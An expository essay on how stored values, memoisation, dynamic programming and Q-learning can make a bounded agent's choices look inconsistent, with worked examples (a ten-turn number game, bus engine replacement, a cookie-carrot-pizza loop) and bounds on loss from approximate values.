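# How caching and dynamic programming can make a bounded agent's preferences look inconsistent

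## What counts as inconsistent preference, and why bounded agents store results

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. In the standard theory, an agent works out where each option leads, scores the outcomes and picks the best. Few real agents have enough time, memory and computing power to do this from scratch for every choice. Those that don't are called bounded agents, and they can save the results of earlier calculations to look up when a similar choice arises. A saved estimate of how good a state or action is can be called a stored value or a cached value. Storing values saves a lot of work, but a stored value may be out of date or leave out something that matters now, so an agent that relies on it can make choices that seem to follow no consistent preferences. Judging whether those choices are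 inconsistent requires a definition of consistent preference.

### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats the comparison as subjective. "Ann prefers the bus to a taxi" describes how Ann ranks the two and leaves open whether the bus is better in any impersonal sense. Some economists define preference by choice, so that whatever Ann takes is what she prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. The two definitions can give different answers for an agent that stores results, because an agent relying on a saved number can choose something other than what it would judge best if it thought the matter through.

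A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, their utility function could assign the three cities 3, 2 and 1. It could also assign them 100, 7 and 0, since only the order matters. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive.

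Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives an example in which it fails. Jay can take job A, which is very stimulating and badly paid, job B, which is fairly stimulating and decently paid, or job C, which is dull and very well paid. He prefers A to B because the extra pay is too small to make up for the less interesting work, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But C pays enough more than A to make up for the duller work, so he prefers C to A. Assigning each job a number can't represent these preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

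A further condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that adding or removing an option the agent does not want should not change which option it picks. A diner who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry, but switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry, breaks this condition. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function over pies cannot behave like this, because the utility of each pie does not depend on the rest of the menu.

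Some breaches of the condition are sensible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite guest called Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. The natural reply is that the observer described the options too coarsely, because taking the last piece of fruit is a different option from taking an apple and leaving an orange. But as Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an observer free to split options as finely as he likes can make any sequence of choices look consistent. Gustafsson's own rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. "Apparent inconsistency" here therefore means a pattern of choices that no single utility function can represent over the options as the observer describes them.

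Choices under risk require stronger conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. Completeness and transitivity are two of the axioms. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that replacing one prize in a lottery with another at least as good, with everything else unchanged, never makes the lottery worse. (This is a separate condition from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns the items on a menu rather than the prizes in a lottery.) People readily violate independence. Many prefer $2,400 for certain to a 100-ticket lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people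 prefer a lottery in which 33 of the 100 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. If u is the utility of money and u(0) = 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) is larger than 0.33 × u(2,500), and the second implies the reverse. This is a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, and decision theorists still disagree about whether it shows that these people choose irrationally or that rationality doesn't require independence.

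### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are a fault is that they can cost an agent money without limit. Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in the 1920s, and Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed it in 1955. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She enters a shop with A. For 10 cents each time, the dealer offers to swap her A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She accepts all three offers and ends up with the stamp she came in with, 30 cents poorer. Her preferences allow the same trades to be repeated indefinitely.

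The argument assumes that the collector can rank packages of stamps and money, that there is always some further sum she would pay for the next swap, however much she has already paid, and that she does not look ahead. If she knows the dealer's whole plan, she can reason backwards from the last offer. She would swap B for A at the end, so accepting B in the middle means ending up with A and a loss of 0.3. She prefers to keep C, so she stops after one swap, having paid 0.1 for a stamp she likes better than the one she brought.

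Gustafsson accepts that foresight protects an agent from the standard money pump, but he builds another that exploits agents with foresight. The dealer makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the agent accepts one. He first offers to let her keep A for a small fee, then offers B in exchange for A, and finally C in exchange for A. If she turns down all three, she keeps A for free. But she knows that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. Her choice at the middle offer is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the first offer is then between B and A with the fee, and she prefers A with the fee. Because she looks ahead, she pays at once for something she could have kept for free.

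The simpler pump is more worrying for a bounded agent, because the agent lacks the resources to reason backwards through every future offer. Gustafsson uses the term "myopic choice" for assessing each decision as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. An agent that acts on a saved comparison of the two options in front of it chooses myopically. It can lose money even without a dealer, because switching between jobs, suppliers or homes usually costs something, and an agent that goes round a cycle pays that cost with each switch.

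### Why exact optimisation is out of reach

Describing many-step problems requires three more terms. A state describes the agent's situation, such as where a commuter is, what time it is and whether it is raining. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as taking the bus, cycling or driving. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, for example "take the bus if it rains, otherwise cycle".

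The calculation is simple to write down for a single decision. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) defines the expected utility of an action a as the sum, over all outcomes s, of P(s|a) × U(s), where P(s|a) is the probability that a leads to s and U(s) is how good s is. The agent computes this for every action and chooses the one with the highest value. This can become impractical when actions lead to further choices. With ten actions available at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences. A machine that checked a billion per second would need about three thousand years to check them all, even if the outcome of every action were certain.

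Better methods help in some cases, such as Markov decision processes, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) notes that efficient algorithms find the best policy when the agent knows the process completely. There is no efficient algorithm for finding the exact best policy when the agent does not know the process or cannot observe the whole state, and nearly every real agent is in that position. Even the efficient algorithms take time that grows with the number of states, and thirty yes-or-no facts about the world are enough to make more than a billion states.

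Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), apply the standard of optimality to an agent's program rather than to its individual actions. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but any real agent needs time to calculate expected utilities. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on the machine it has. In a tournament, that is the program with the best expected results under tournament conditions, and it may make many moves that a perfect player would not. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) takes a similar approach. It either makes the agent's utility depend on the running time or memory of its algorithm as well as on the payoff, or limits the number of memory states the agent can use. In these models, some human behaviour that looks irrational under the standard theory is the best use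 of a limited memory.

On either view, storing results is reasonable, and an agent that does it well will still sometimes choose wrongly. A habit, or a neural network that has learned to output an estimate directly, works much like a literal table of stored results.

### Cycles, context reversals and stable misrankings

Stored results can go wrong in several ways, and the differences affect what an observer can conclude from the agent's choices. Suppose the commuter saves judgments from past mornings. The bus was better than the bicycle on a wet day, the bicycle was better than the car in heavy traffic, and the car was better than the bus during a bus strike. Each judgment was right that day, but its key, the description an agent uses to store and look up a value, named only the two vehicles and left out the weather, traffic or strike. On an ordinary morning, the saved judgments form a cycle,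 and anyone who sold the commuter swaps between tickets could run the money pump.

An agent that saves one number for each option and always takes the option with the larger number cannot have a strict preference cycle, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Such a cycle therefore suggests that the agent either compares options pair by pair or uses different numbers for the same option in different comparisons.

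In a **context reversal**, the agent ranks A above B in one setting and B above A in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a saver who prefers a decent retirement to a small indulgence well in advance, but prefers the indulgence each time the moment to save arrives. Stored results can produce the same pattern if the setting determines which entry the agent looks up, such as one number for the bicycle on a weekday list and another on a weekend list. Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on whether the setting changes anything the agent cares about. For example, a visitor might stay for tea when the alternative is going home, but go home when the host offers tea or cocaine. His ranking of tea and home has reversed, but this need not be a mistake, because he learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

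A **stable misranking** is harder to spot. Suppose the commuter once misread a map, saved a time of 40 minutes for a bicycle ride that takes 25, and has taken the 30-minute bus ever since. These choices are complete and transitive, they do not change with the menu, and no dealer can exploit them to pump money from the commuter. A utility function represents them perfectly, and an observer would infer that the commuter likes buses. But the commuter wants to arrive early. That goal belongs to terminal utility, the score an agent gives to final outcomes for their own sake, while the saved time is an estimate of the bicycle's instrumental value, its worth as a means. Testing the choices for consistency with one another will not reveal the error, because it shows up only when someone compares the estimate with terminal utility.

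### Where the idea comes from

Richard Bellman began working on multistage decisions in the summer of 1949 at the RAND Corporation, which worked for the US Air Force. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) collects the relevant passages from his autobiography. By his own account, Bellman chose the name "dynamic programming" in 1950 partly to hide his mathematics from a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The method solves a many-step problem by solving each sub-problem once and building the answer from the stored solutions. Bellman recalled his shock at finding that the best use of resources depended on both how much remained and how much time was left. He concluded that the solution is a policy, which tells the decision-maker what to do "in this portion of state space with this amount of time left". Even in this early work, the key for looking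 up a stored solution included the time left.

Storage became a general tool for computer programs later. In *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, Michie (1968) proposed a simple form of rote learning to make programs more efficient through experience. His collaborator Popplestone (1998) quotes the central proposal in a summary, *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*. Every function gets a "rule part", which computes the answer, and a "rote part", a table of answers already found. The machine uses whichever is more convenient, and each computation by rule adds an entry to the table. Programmers now call this technique memoisation. Michie's example was the factorial function with a table of at most 100 entries.

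A stored value for taking the bus can go out of date, unlike that table's entry for the factorial of 7, which will never change. Michie also allowed the rule to modify itself to match the table better, even where the table's contents came from somewhere else, so he had already considered that the two might differ.

In April 2024, researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of the internal structure of goal-directed agents, applied this to preferences. They described an agent that holds a model of the world, updates it by the rules of probability and chooses by expected utility. It differs from the textbook agent only in that it stores instrumental values, because recomputing them from its final goals would take too much computation. It computes most of these values from other stored values. The stored values can then become inconsistent with one another or with the agent's utility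 function, and the agent may need a lot of reflection to resolve the inconsistencies. It can find some of them locally by checking neighbouring entries against the Bellman equation, the condition that a state's value equals the best value obtainable from the states reachable next, plus any immediate reward.

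## How dynamic programming replaces repeated search with stored values

The Fibonacci numbers are a simple case in which storing results saves work. Each one is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), so fib(n) = fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2), with fib(0) = fib(1) = 1. A program that follows this rule literally computes fib(5) from fib(4) and fib(3), then fib(4) from fib(3) and fib(2), and so on. It ends up computing fib(3) twice and fib(2) three times, and makes 15 function calls in total. Each increase of one in n multiplies the number of calls by about 1.6, so the running time grows exponentially. Finding fib(30) takes about 2.7 million calls, and a machine that made a billion calls per second would need more than 30,000 years to find fib(100).

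A memoised version of the program saves each result in a table, so it works out each Fibonacci number only once. Finding fib(100) then takes 99 additions, and the time to find fib(n) grows linearly with n. Michie compared such a table to a card index that someone might build if he was often asked for the highest common factor of two numbers.

### A game with ten turns

The Fibonacci program has no choices to make. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, applies the same technique to a game that does involve choices. The player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn, the player applies one of four operations:

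- If the number is divisible by 5, double it. Otherwise, leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- If the number is even, halve it. Otherwise, multiply it by 3 and add 1.

An operation that would take the number below 0 or above 99 does nothing. Points depend only on the final number, according to a utility function that can be as irregular as the game's designer likes.

Four choices on each of ten turns make 4^10 = 1,048,576 paths from one starting number. A program that follows them all repeats a lot of work, because many paths reach the same number. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. The sixteen two-turn paths end on only 13 different numbers, since 22, 24 and 70 each come up twice. After ten turns, the more than one million paths end on at most 100 different numbers.

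To avoid the repetition, let V(n, t) be the best final score the player can reach from the number n after t turns. After the tenth turn there is nothing left to choose, so V(n, 10) is just the utility of n. Before that,

V(n, t) = max over the four operations f of V(f(n), t + 1)

This is the Bellman equation for the game. The table indexes each value by the number and the turns taken, t. With 100 numbers and 11 values of t, it has at most 1,100 entries. Each of the 1,000 entries before the end of the game takes four operations to fill in, or about 4,000 in all. The difference between the number of paths and the number of entries grows quickly with the length of the game. A hundred-turn version would have about 10^60 paths but only 10,100 entries.

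The program can fill in the table backwards from the last turn, which is the usual form of dynamic programming. It can also memoise the recursive function, which fills in only the entries it needs. Wentworth treats the two as the same for this purpose.

Suppose that each final number is worth its own size in points, and the player has reached 23 with two turns left. The table gives the following values for the next turn:

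| Operation | New number | Stored value with one turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Double if divisible by 5 | 23 | 70 |
| Add 2 | 25 | 76 |
| Subtract 1 | 22 | 24 |
| Halve, or multiply by 3 and add 1 | 70 | 72 |

The player adds 2 because 25 has the highest stored value, and goes on to finish on 76. Moving to 70, the biggest number available, would have led to a finish of 72 at most. The player only has to compare four stored values and doesn't need to know yet how 25 leads to 76. A player who does this on every turn with a correct table gets the best score possible from the starting number.

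In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) derived an equation of this form for any process in which only the final state matters and each decision has only one possible result. He argued that the older method, which compares whole sequences of decisions, demands too much information. To act well now, a decision-maker needs only a policy. His principle of optimality justifies this shortcut: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the state it led to. In the game, a program can therefore discard every way of continuing from 25 except the best one.

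### Rewards, chance and discounting

In most decisions, unlike in the number game, the agent may gain or lose something at every step and may not know for certain where an action will lead. Bellman handled chance by replacing the value of the next state with the average value of the possible next states. He noted that chance makes comparing whole sequences of decisions virtually impossible, because the right second decision depends on how the first one turned out.

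The general Bellman equation, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes it, is

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′|s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The discount factor γ (gamma) reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward three steps away is multiplied by γ³. The number game is a special case in which the state includes the number of turns taken, nothing is random, rewards come only at the end, and γ = 1.

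Rawat works through a small example about replacing bus engines. In each period, a manager either keeps an engine or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and the engine has an even chance of becoming a high-mileage one. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and always provides a low-mileage one for the next period. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 5.34 for a low-mileage engine and 4.31 for a high-mileage one. Replacing a high-mileage engine is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31, while keeping it is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, so the manager should replace it.

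This problem has no last period to work backwards from, and each value depends on the other. A method called value iteration solves it by starting with arbitrary values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. If both values start at zero, the first pass gives 1 and 0.2, and the second gives 1.54 and 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the proof that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the engine problem, 60 passes are enough to bring both values within 0.01 of the correct ones.

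The manager's choices become correct long before the stored values do. After one pass, the stored values of 1 and 0.2 are far too low. But for a high-mileage engine, they give replacement a value of −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.40 and keeping it a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, so a manager who relied on them would already replace it. The manager would also correctly keep a low-mileage engine. Choices depend only on which option has the higher value, so an inaccurate table can produce perfect decisions, and someone who saw only the decisions could not tell that the table was wrong.

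The discount factor also affects what an observer can infer. Rawat points out that economists treat it as part of an agent's preferences, a measure of impatience. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Researchers in that field often choose the discount factor for mathematical convenience, because discounting keeps infinite sums finite and makes value iteration converge. An agent with γ = 0.9 will take a reward of 1 now over 1.1 in the next period, whether or not its designer meant it to be impatient.

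### When stored values are exact

Storing values saves work only if the same sub-problems recur. The number game is easy because so many paths lead back to the same 100 numbers. If every path led to numbers that no other path reached, the table would need a separate entry for each path and would save no work.

The stored values are correct only if the key contains everything about the past that affects the future. If the payoff equals the final number, 23 is worth 70 with one turn left, 76 with two and 82 with three, so a table with one entry for 23 would be wrong most of the time. Other rules would require a longer key. If the player could use the doubling operation only once, for example, the key would also have to record whether the player had used it, and the table would grow to 2,200 entries.

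The key for the engine problem need not include the time. The manager faces the same endless future in every period, so an engine of a given mileage always has the same value. Ding distinguishes policies that use only the current state from policies that can use the whole history of states, actions and rewards. When the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and these rules never change, some policy that uses only the current state is optimal, so remembering the history would not help the agent.

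The third condition is that the agent must be able to build up the objective step by step. A score for the final state meets this condition, and so does a sum of discounted rewards. But if the player's score were the gap between the largest and smallest numbers visited during the game, a player at 23 who had already visited 2 would usually want to go up, while one who had already visited 95 would usually want to go down. There would be no single best continuation from 23, so the principle of optimality would fail for the original key.

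Adding the largest and smallest numbers so far to the key would make the stored values exact again. But the table would then have up to 1,888,700 entries, and filling it in would take more work than following all 1,048,576 paths from one starting number. A bounded agent often has to choose between a key long enough to be exact and a table small enough to use.

### Storing the values of actions

The table for the number game stores the value of each state. To use it, the player must know the rules, because learning that 25 is worth 76 is no help to someone who doesn't know which operation leads to 25. In a game of chance, the player would also need to know the probabilities.

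A table of action values avoids this. It stores a number, called a Q-value, for each pair of state and action. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and choosing optimally afterwards. The agent looks up its current state and takes the action with the highest Q-value, without predicting which state will follow. The table is larger, and the number game would need 4,000 Q-values for the turns on which the player has a choice. The engine problem has four Q-values. Keeping a low-mileage engine is worth 5.34 and replacing it is worth 4.31, while keeping a high-mileage engine is worth 4.08 and replacing it is worth 4.31.

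The agent can also learn Q-values from experience, without knowing the rewards or probabilities beforehand. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, the agent takes an action a in state s, receives a reward r, finds itself in state s′ and changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The part in square brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the table. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

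Suppose the manager starts with every Q-value at zero and uses a learning rate of 0.5. She keeps a low-mileage engine and earns 1, and the engine now has high mileage. The entry for keeping a low-mileage engine rises to 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5. She then replaces the engine at a cost of 0.5 and has a low-mileage engine again. The entry for replacing a high-mileage engine becomes 0.5 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = −0.025. This calculation used the 0.5 she had stored one step earlier, although the correct value is 5.34.

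Wentworth points out that most stored values come from other stored values in this way. In the number game, only the 100 entries for the end of the game come directly from the utility function, and the other 1,000 come from entries one turn later. Most of an agent's values are only as accurate as the values they are calculated from, so an early mistake or a corrupted entry can affect many others. People can also pick up values without calculating them, as when someone in Wentworth's example values broccoli more highly after hearing that it is healthy.

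Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning's whole table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at the right pace. For each entry, the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/(k + 1) on the kth try satisfies this, but a fixed rate of 0.5 does not. With a fixed rate, chance events keep pushing the estimates up and down.

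Watkins and Dayan's proof shows precisely what a learned value represents. They imagine writing each of the agent's experiences on a card, with the state, action, reward and next state, and stacking the cards in order. To take an action in this card game, a player searches down from the top of the deck for a card with her current state and that action. She then tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the learning rate for that experience. On heads, she collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with only the cards below. On tails, she throws the card away and keeps looking. If she reaches the bottom, she receives the initial value the agent assigned to that state and action.

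The Q-values in the agent's table are exactly the optimal values for this card game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real world, and its optimal values approach the real ones. At any finite stage, though, the table's values are optimal for a replay of the agent's past, including the arbitrary values it started with.

### Learned functions

Checkers has around 10^20 positions, too many for any agent to store a separate value for each. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 kept a record of positions it had met in play, together with the results of its analysis. When a later search ended at one of these positions, the program could use the stored result and in effect look further ahead than its time allowed. For new positions, it used a formula that added up features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, each multiplied by a weight the program had learned by playing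 against itself. As Rawat notes, this replaced the full table of values with a few dozen numbers.

Neural networks do the same job with many more weights. Rawat describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro published in 1994. It used a small network, with 80 units between input and output, to estimate the chance of winning from any position. It then chose the legal move that led to the position with the best estimate. A version trained on 1.5 million games against itself played almost as well as a former world champion. It could evaluate positions it had never seen in training because it had learned from similar ones.

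Generalising in this way can spoil correct estimates, because changing a weight alters the estimates for many states at once, while changing a table entry alters only one. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a table, and Watkins and Dayan note that the method may not converge correctly with other representations. Rawat recounts that in 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a six-state problem in which Q-learning with a weighted sum of features makes the weights grow without limit. This instability comes from combining three things, any two of which are safe together: a learned function, estimates that build on other estimates, and experience gathered under a different policy from the one the agent is evaluating.

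Later systems made the combination work in practice with some engineering. The deep Q-network of 2015, which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels, calculated its new estimates from an older copy of its own weights. It updated the copy only occasionally, so the target didn't shift with every change to the network. The program outperformed humans on 29 of 49 games.

The writer Gwern Branwen has objected that "cached" is a misleading word for values of this kind and prefers "amortized". "Cached" suggests a database of things an agent knows, but a trained network is closer to a skill. Amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the agent does the heavy calculation during training, and each later decision uses the result with little further computation. Branwen compares this to compiling a program, which makes the program fast but less flexible.

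His example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi. Its network gives quick judgments based on all the searches the program has done in training. During a game, the program starts from those judgments and searches ahead to improve on them, and in training it uses the improved results to update the network. Agents can therefore fall anywhere between pure reflex and long deliberation, depending on how much time they have. The word "amortized" fits AlphaZero's network better than "cached" does, because the network has no separate entry for a position that someone could look up, correct or delete.

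## Checking stored values against each other

A program can sometimes find a wrong entry in its table without repeating the calculation that produced it. In the table of Fibonacci numbers, where fib(0) = fib(1) = 1, entries 4, 5 and 6 should be 5, 8 and 13. If entry 6 is 11 instead, those three entries are enough to show that something is wrong, because 5 + 8 is not 11. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth calls a cache coherent when its entries satisfy all the local relationships of this kind that they should. (His post numbers these entries one place too high, but the test works in the same way.)

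A failed check shows that an error is nearby, but not which entry is wrong or how far the error has spread. If the program computed its later entries from the 11 in entry 6, entry 7 would be 8 + 11 = 19 and entry 8 would be 11 + 19 = 30. Every later entry would be wrong, but only the check on entry 6 would fail.

A table can also pass every check and still be wrong. If entry 1 is mistakenly 2, the table runs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21. From the third entry on, each number is the sum of the two before it, yet every entry except the first is wrong. Passing the checks guarantees correct values only if the starting entries are correct.

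In the number game, each check compares an entry with the entries for the numbers the player can reach on the next turn. For 23 after five turns, the table should satisfy

V(23, 5) = max of V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6) and V(70, 6)

If the payoff is the final number, the four entries on the right are 88, 94, 80 and 78, so V(23, 5) should be 94. (The player gets there by adding 2 four times to reach 31, then multiplying by 3 and adding 1.)

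Suppose someone changes V(22, 6) from 80 to 99. A player at 23 will subtract 1, hoping to finish on 99, but will finish on 80 at best, 14 points below what was possible. The check on V(23, 5) fails, because 94 is no longer the largest of the four values. If the wrong value were 90, this check would pass and the player at 23 would still choose correctly. The error would still show up in other checks, such as the check of V(22, 6) against the entries for turn 7.

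The full table has 1,000 of these checks. If they all pass and the 100 entries for the end of the game match the utility function, every value in the table is correct. Running all the checks takes about as much work as filling in the table again, so a bounded agent saves effort only if it skips some of them.

### Checks that work for any goal

Wentworth points out that the checks are the same for every terminal utility. If the player scored points only for finishing on 7, most of the values would change, but V(23, 5) would still have to equal the largest of the same four entries. The utility function directly determines only the 100 entries for the end of the game. The checks depend on the environment, in this case the rules about which numbers lead to which.

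Someone who found the table without knowing the purpose of the game could therefore still test whether its values were consistent, but not whether they served the right purpose. If a designer who wanted high numbers had entered the utility function with the sign reversed, the table would guide players towards 0 and still pass all 1,000 checks.

### A loop with a cookie, a carrot and a pizza

An observer usually sees an agent's choices but not its stored values. Wentworth therefore asks whether any coherent set of values could explain a given policy. In his example, the agent holds one item of food at time 1 and can keep it or swap it. Its policy is to swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie.

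Suppose the agent always takes the option with the highest value and picks at random when there is a tie. This agent never picks at random, so there are no ties. The first swap then implies that a carrot at time 2 is worth more than a cookie at time 2. The others imply that a pizza is worth more than a carrot and that a cookie is worth more than a pizza. Together, the swaps imply that a cookie at time 2 is worth more than itself, so no value function fits the policy.

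Under a more lenient rule, the agent must never take an option when a higher-valued one is available, but can break ties in any way. Each "more than" then becomes "at least as much as", and the three items must all have the same value. This removes the contradiction, but the values no longer explain why the agent swaps. Giving everything the same value would be consistent with any policy, so Wentworth excludes that case as trivial. A nontrivial value function could still exist if other foods had different values. Each additional loop forces more items to be equal, and with enough loops only the trivial function remains.

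The argument depends on the three choices being alternatives at the same moment. Suppose the agent starts with a cookie and swaps it for a carrot, then a pizza, then a cookie again, after which the game ends. If swaps are free, the agent ends up with a cookie and has lost nothing compared with keeping the first one throughout.

A loop of this kind cannot come from a single fixed number for each item at time 2, but it can easily come from Q-values, because each action in each state has its own entry:

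| Item at time 1 | Stored value of keeping it | Stored value of swapping it |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 1 | 2 (for a carrot) |
| Carrot | 1 | 2 (for a pizza) |
| Pizza | 1 | 2 (for a cookie) |

The agent has a carrot at time 2 whether it swaps a cookie or keeps a carrot, yet the table gives these actions different values. If only the final item matters, the two entries should be equal. The same applies to the two ways of having a pizza and the two ways of having a cookie. A table that satisfied all three equalities could not produce the loop, but the agent's lookup procedure does not enforce them.

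### Incoherent values can produce coherent choices

A system whose values fail the checks can still act to maximise a utility function over final outcomes, contrary to another of Wentworth's claims. If we add 7 to every turn 6 entry in the correct table for the number game, all 100 checks between turns 5 and 6 fail, and so do all 100 between turns 6 and 7. But a player choosing a move on turn 5 compares the turn 6 entries only with one another. Since they have all gone up by 7, the player makes the same choice as before and still gets the best possible score.

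The same is true of any change that preserves the order of the entries within each turn, such as replacing them with their ranks. The failed checks do show that the stored numbers are not the correct values for any utility function over final outcomes. To show that the behaviour is incoherent, an observer has to examine the choices, as Wentworth does with the cookie loop. A coherent table, by contrast, always leads to coherent choices, because a player who follows it gets the best result according to the table's final entries.

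### The cost of wrong values

Wentworth left approximation as an open question, but he expected that an agent whose values were far from coherent would also be far from maximising any utility function. The table with 7 added to one turn is a counterexample, because the addition doesn't change the agent's choices, and adding 7 million wouldn't either. However, a guarantee in the other direction limits how much an agent can lose by acting on slightly wrong values.

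Suppose that every stored value is within ε (epsilon) of the correct one, and that the agent always takes the action that looks best according to those values. Researchers call such a policy greedy. The agent may have overvalued the state it moves to by ε and undervalued a better one by ε. Because both states are one step away, the mistake costs at most 2γε, where γ is the discount factor. The agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, so its total loss is at most

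2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 1, the loss is at most 18 when γ = 0.9 and at most 198 when γ = 0.99. Rawat calls the bound pessimistic but finite. It comes from Singh and Yee (1994). *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* tightens an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas and extends it to Q-learning. The bound shows that a program that replaces its table with a learned function can avoid catastrophic losses, as long as the function is accurate enough in every state.

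An agent can lose almost the full 18. In one example, the agent is in a cold room, where it loses 1.79 each period it stays, and it can move without loss to a warm room where nothing more will happen to it. The correct value of each room is 0, because the agent can leave the cold room at once. But the agent has stored 1 for the cold room and −1 for the warm one. By these values, staying is worth −1.79 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.89, while leaving is worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.90. The agent therefore stays forever and loses 1.79 / (1 − 0.9) = 17.9.

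The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* derive a similar result for Q-values by the same method. The agent compares Q-values directly, so the discount does not reduce the first mistake and the bound becomes 2ε / (1 − γ), or 20 in this example. Mastin and Jaillet, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, note that similar bounds exist for problems that end after a fixed number of steps and have no discounting. The number game is one of these. If every entry is within 1 of its correct value and the final scores are exact, the player can lose at most 2 points on each of the first nine turns, so the total loss is again at most 18.

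These bounds start from the error in each value, which an agent can measure only if it knows the correct values. A local check instead measures the Bellman error, the gap between an entry and the value its neighbours imply. This gap can be much smaller than the error in the value. In the example of the two rooms, the entry for the warm room should equal 0.9 times itself, since nothing happens there. The stored value of −1 is wrong by 1, but the check compares it with −0.9 and finds a gap of only 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the gap would be 0.01.

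*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) investigated this problem in learned value functions and found that a low Bellman error does not indicate accurate values. Functions trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had lower Bellman errors than functions trained by other methods, but their values were less accurate.

If every state is checked and no check fails by more than δ (delta), no value is wrong by more than δ / (1 − γ), because each entry adds at most δ to the discounted error it takes from its neighbours. The greedy policy then loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ), which is 2 when δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (2010) credits a bound on this loss to Williams and Baird (1994). This guarantee is easy to use with a small table, but a learned function may cover far more states than anyone can check. A low average error over a sample of states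 does not rule out a large error elsewhere.

### A theorem about policies

In August 2024, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* generalized the argument about loops. The theorem applies to an agent that observes the whole state of a deterministic environment in which only the final state has value. Under these conditions, some policies are optimal only for a utility function that gives every final state the same score. These are exactly the policies whose choices force all final states to have equal value.

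In the number game, a policy's choices can imply that two states have equal value. From 4, a player can stay or move to 6, 3 or 2. From 6, the player can stay or move to 8, 5 or 3. A player at either number can therefore choose between 6 and 3. Suppose that, with two turns left, a policy moves from 4 to 6 but from 6 to 3. If the policy is optimal, the first move implies that 6 is worth at least as much as 3 with one turn left, and the second implies the reverse, so 6 and 3 must have the same value at that point.

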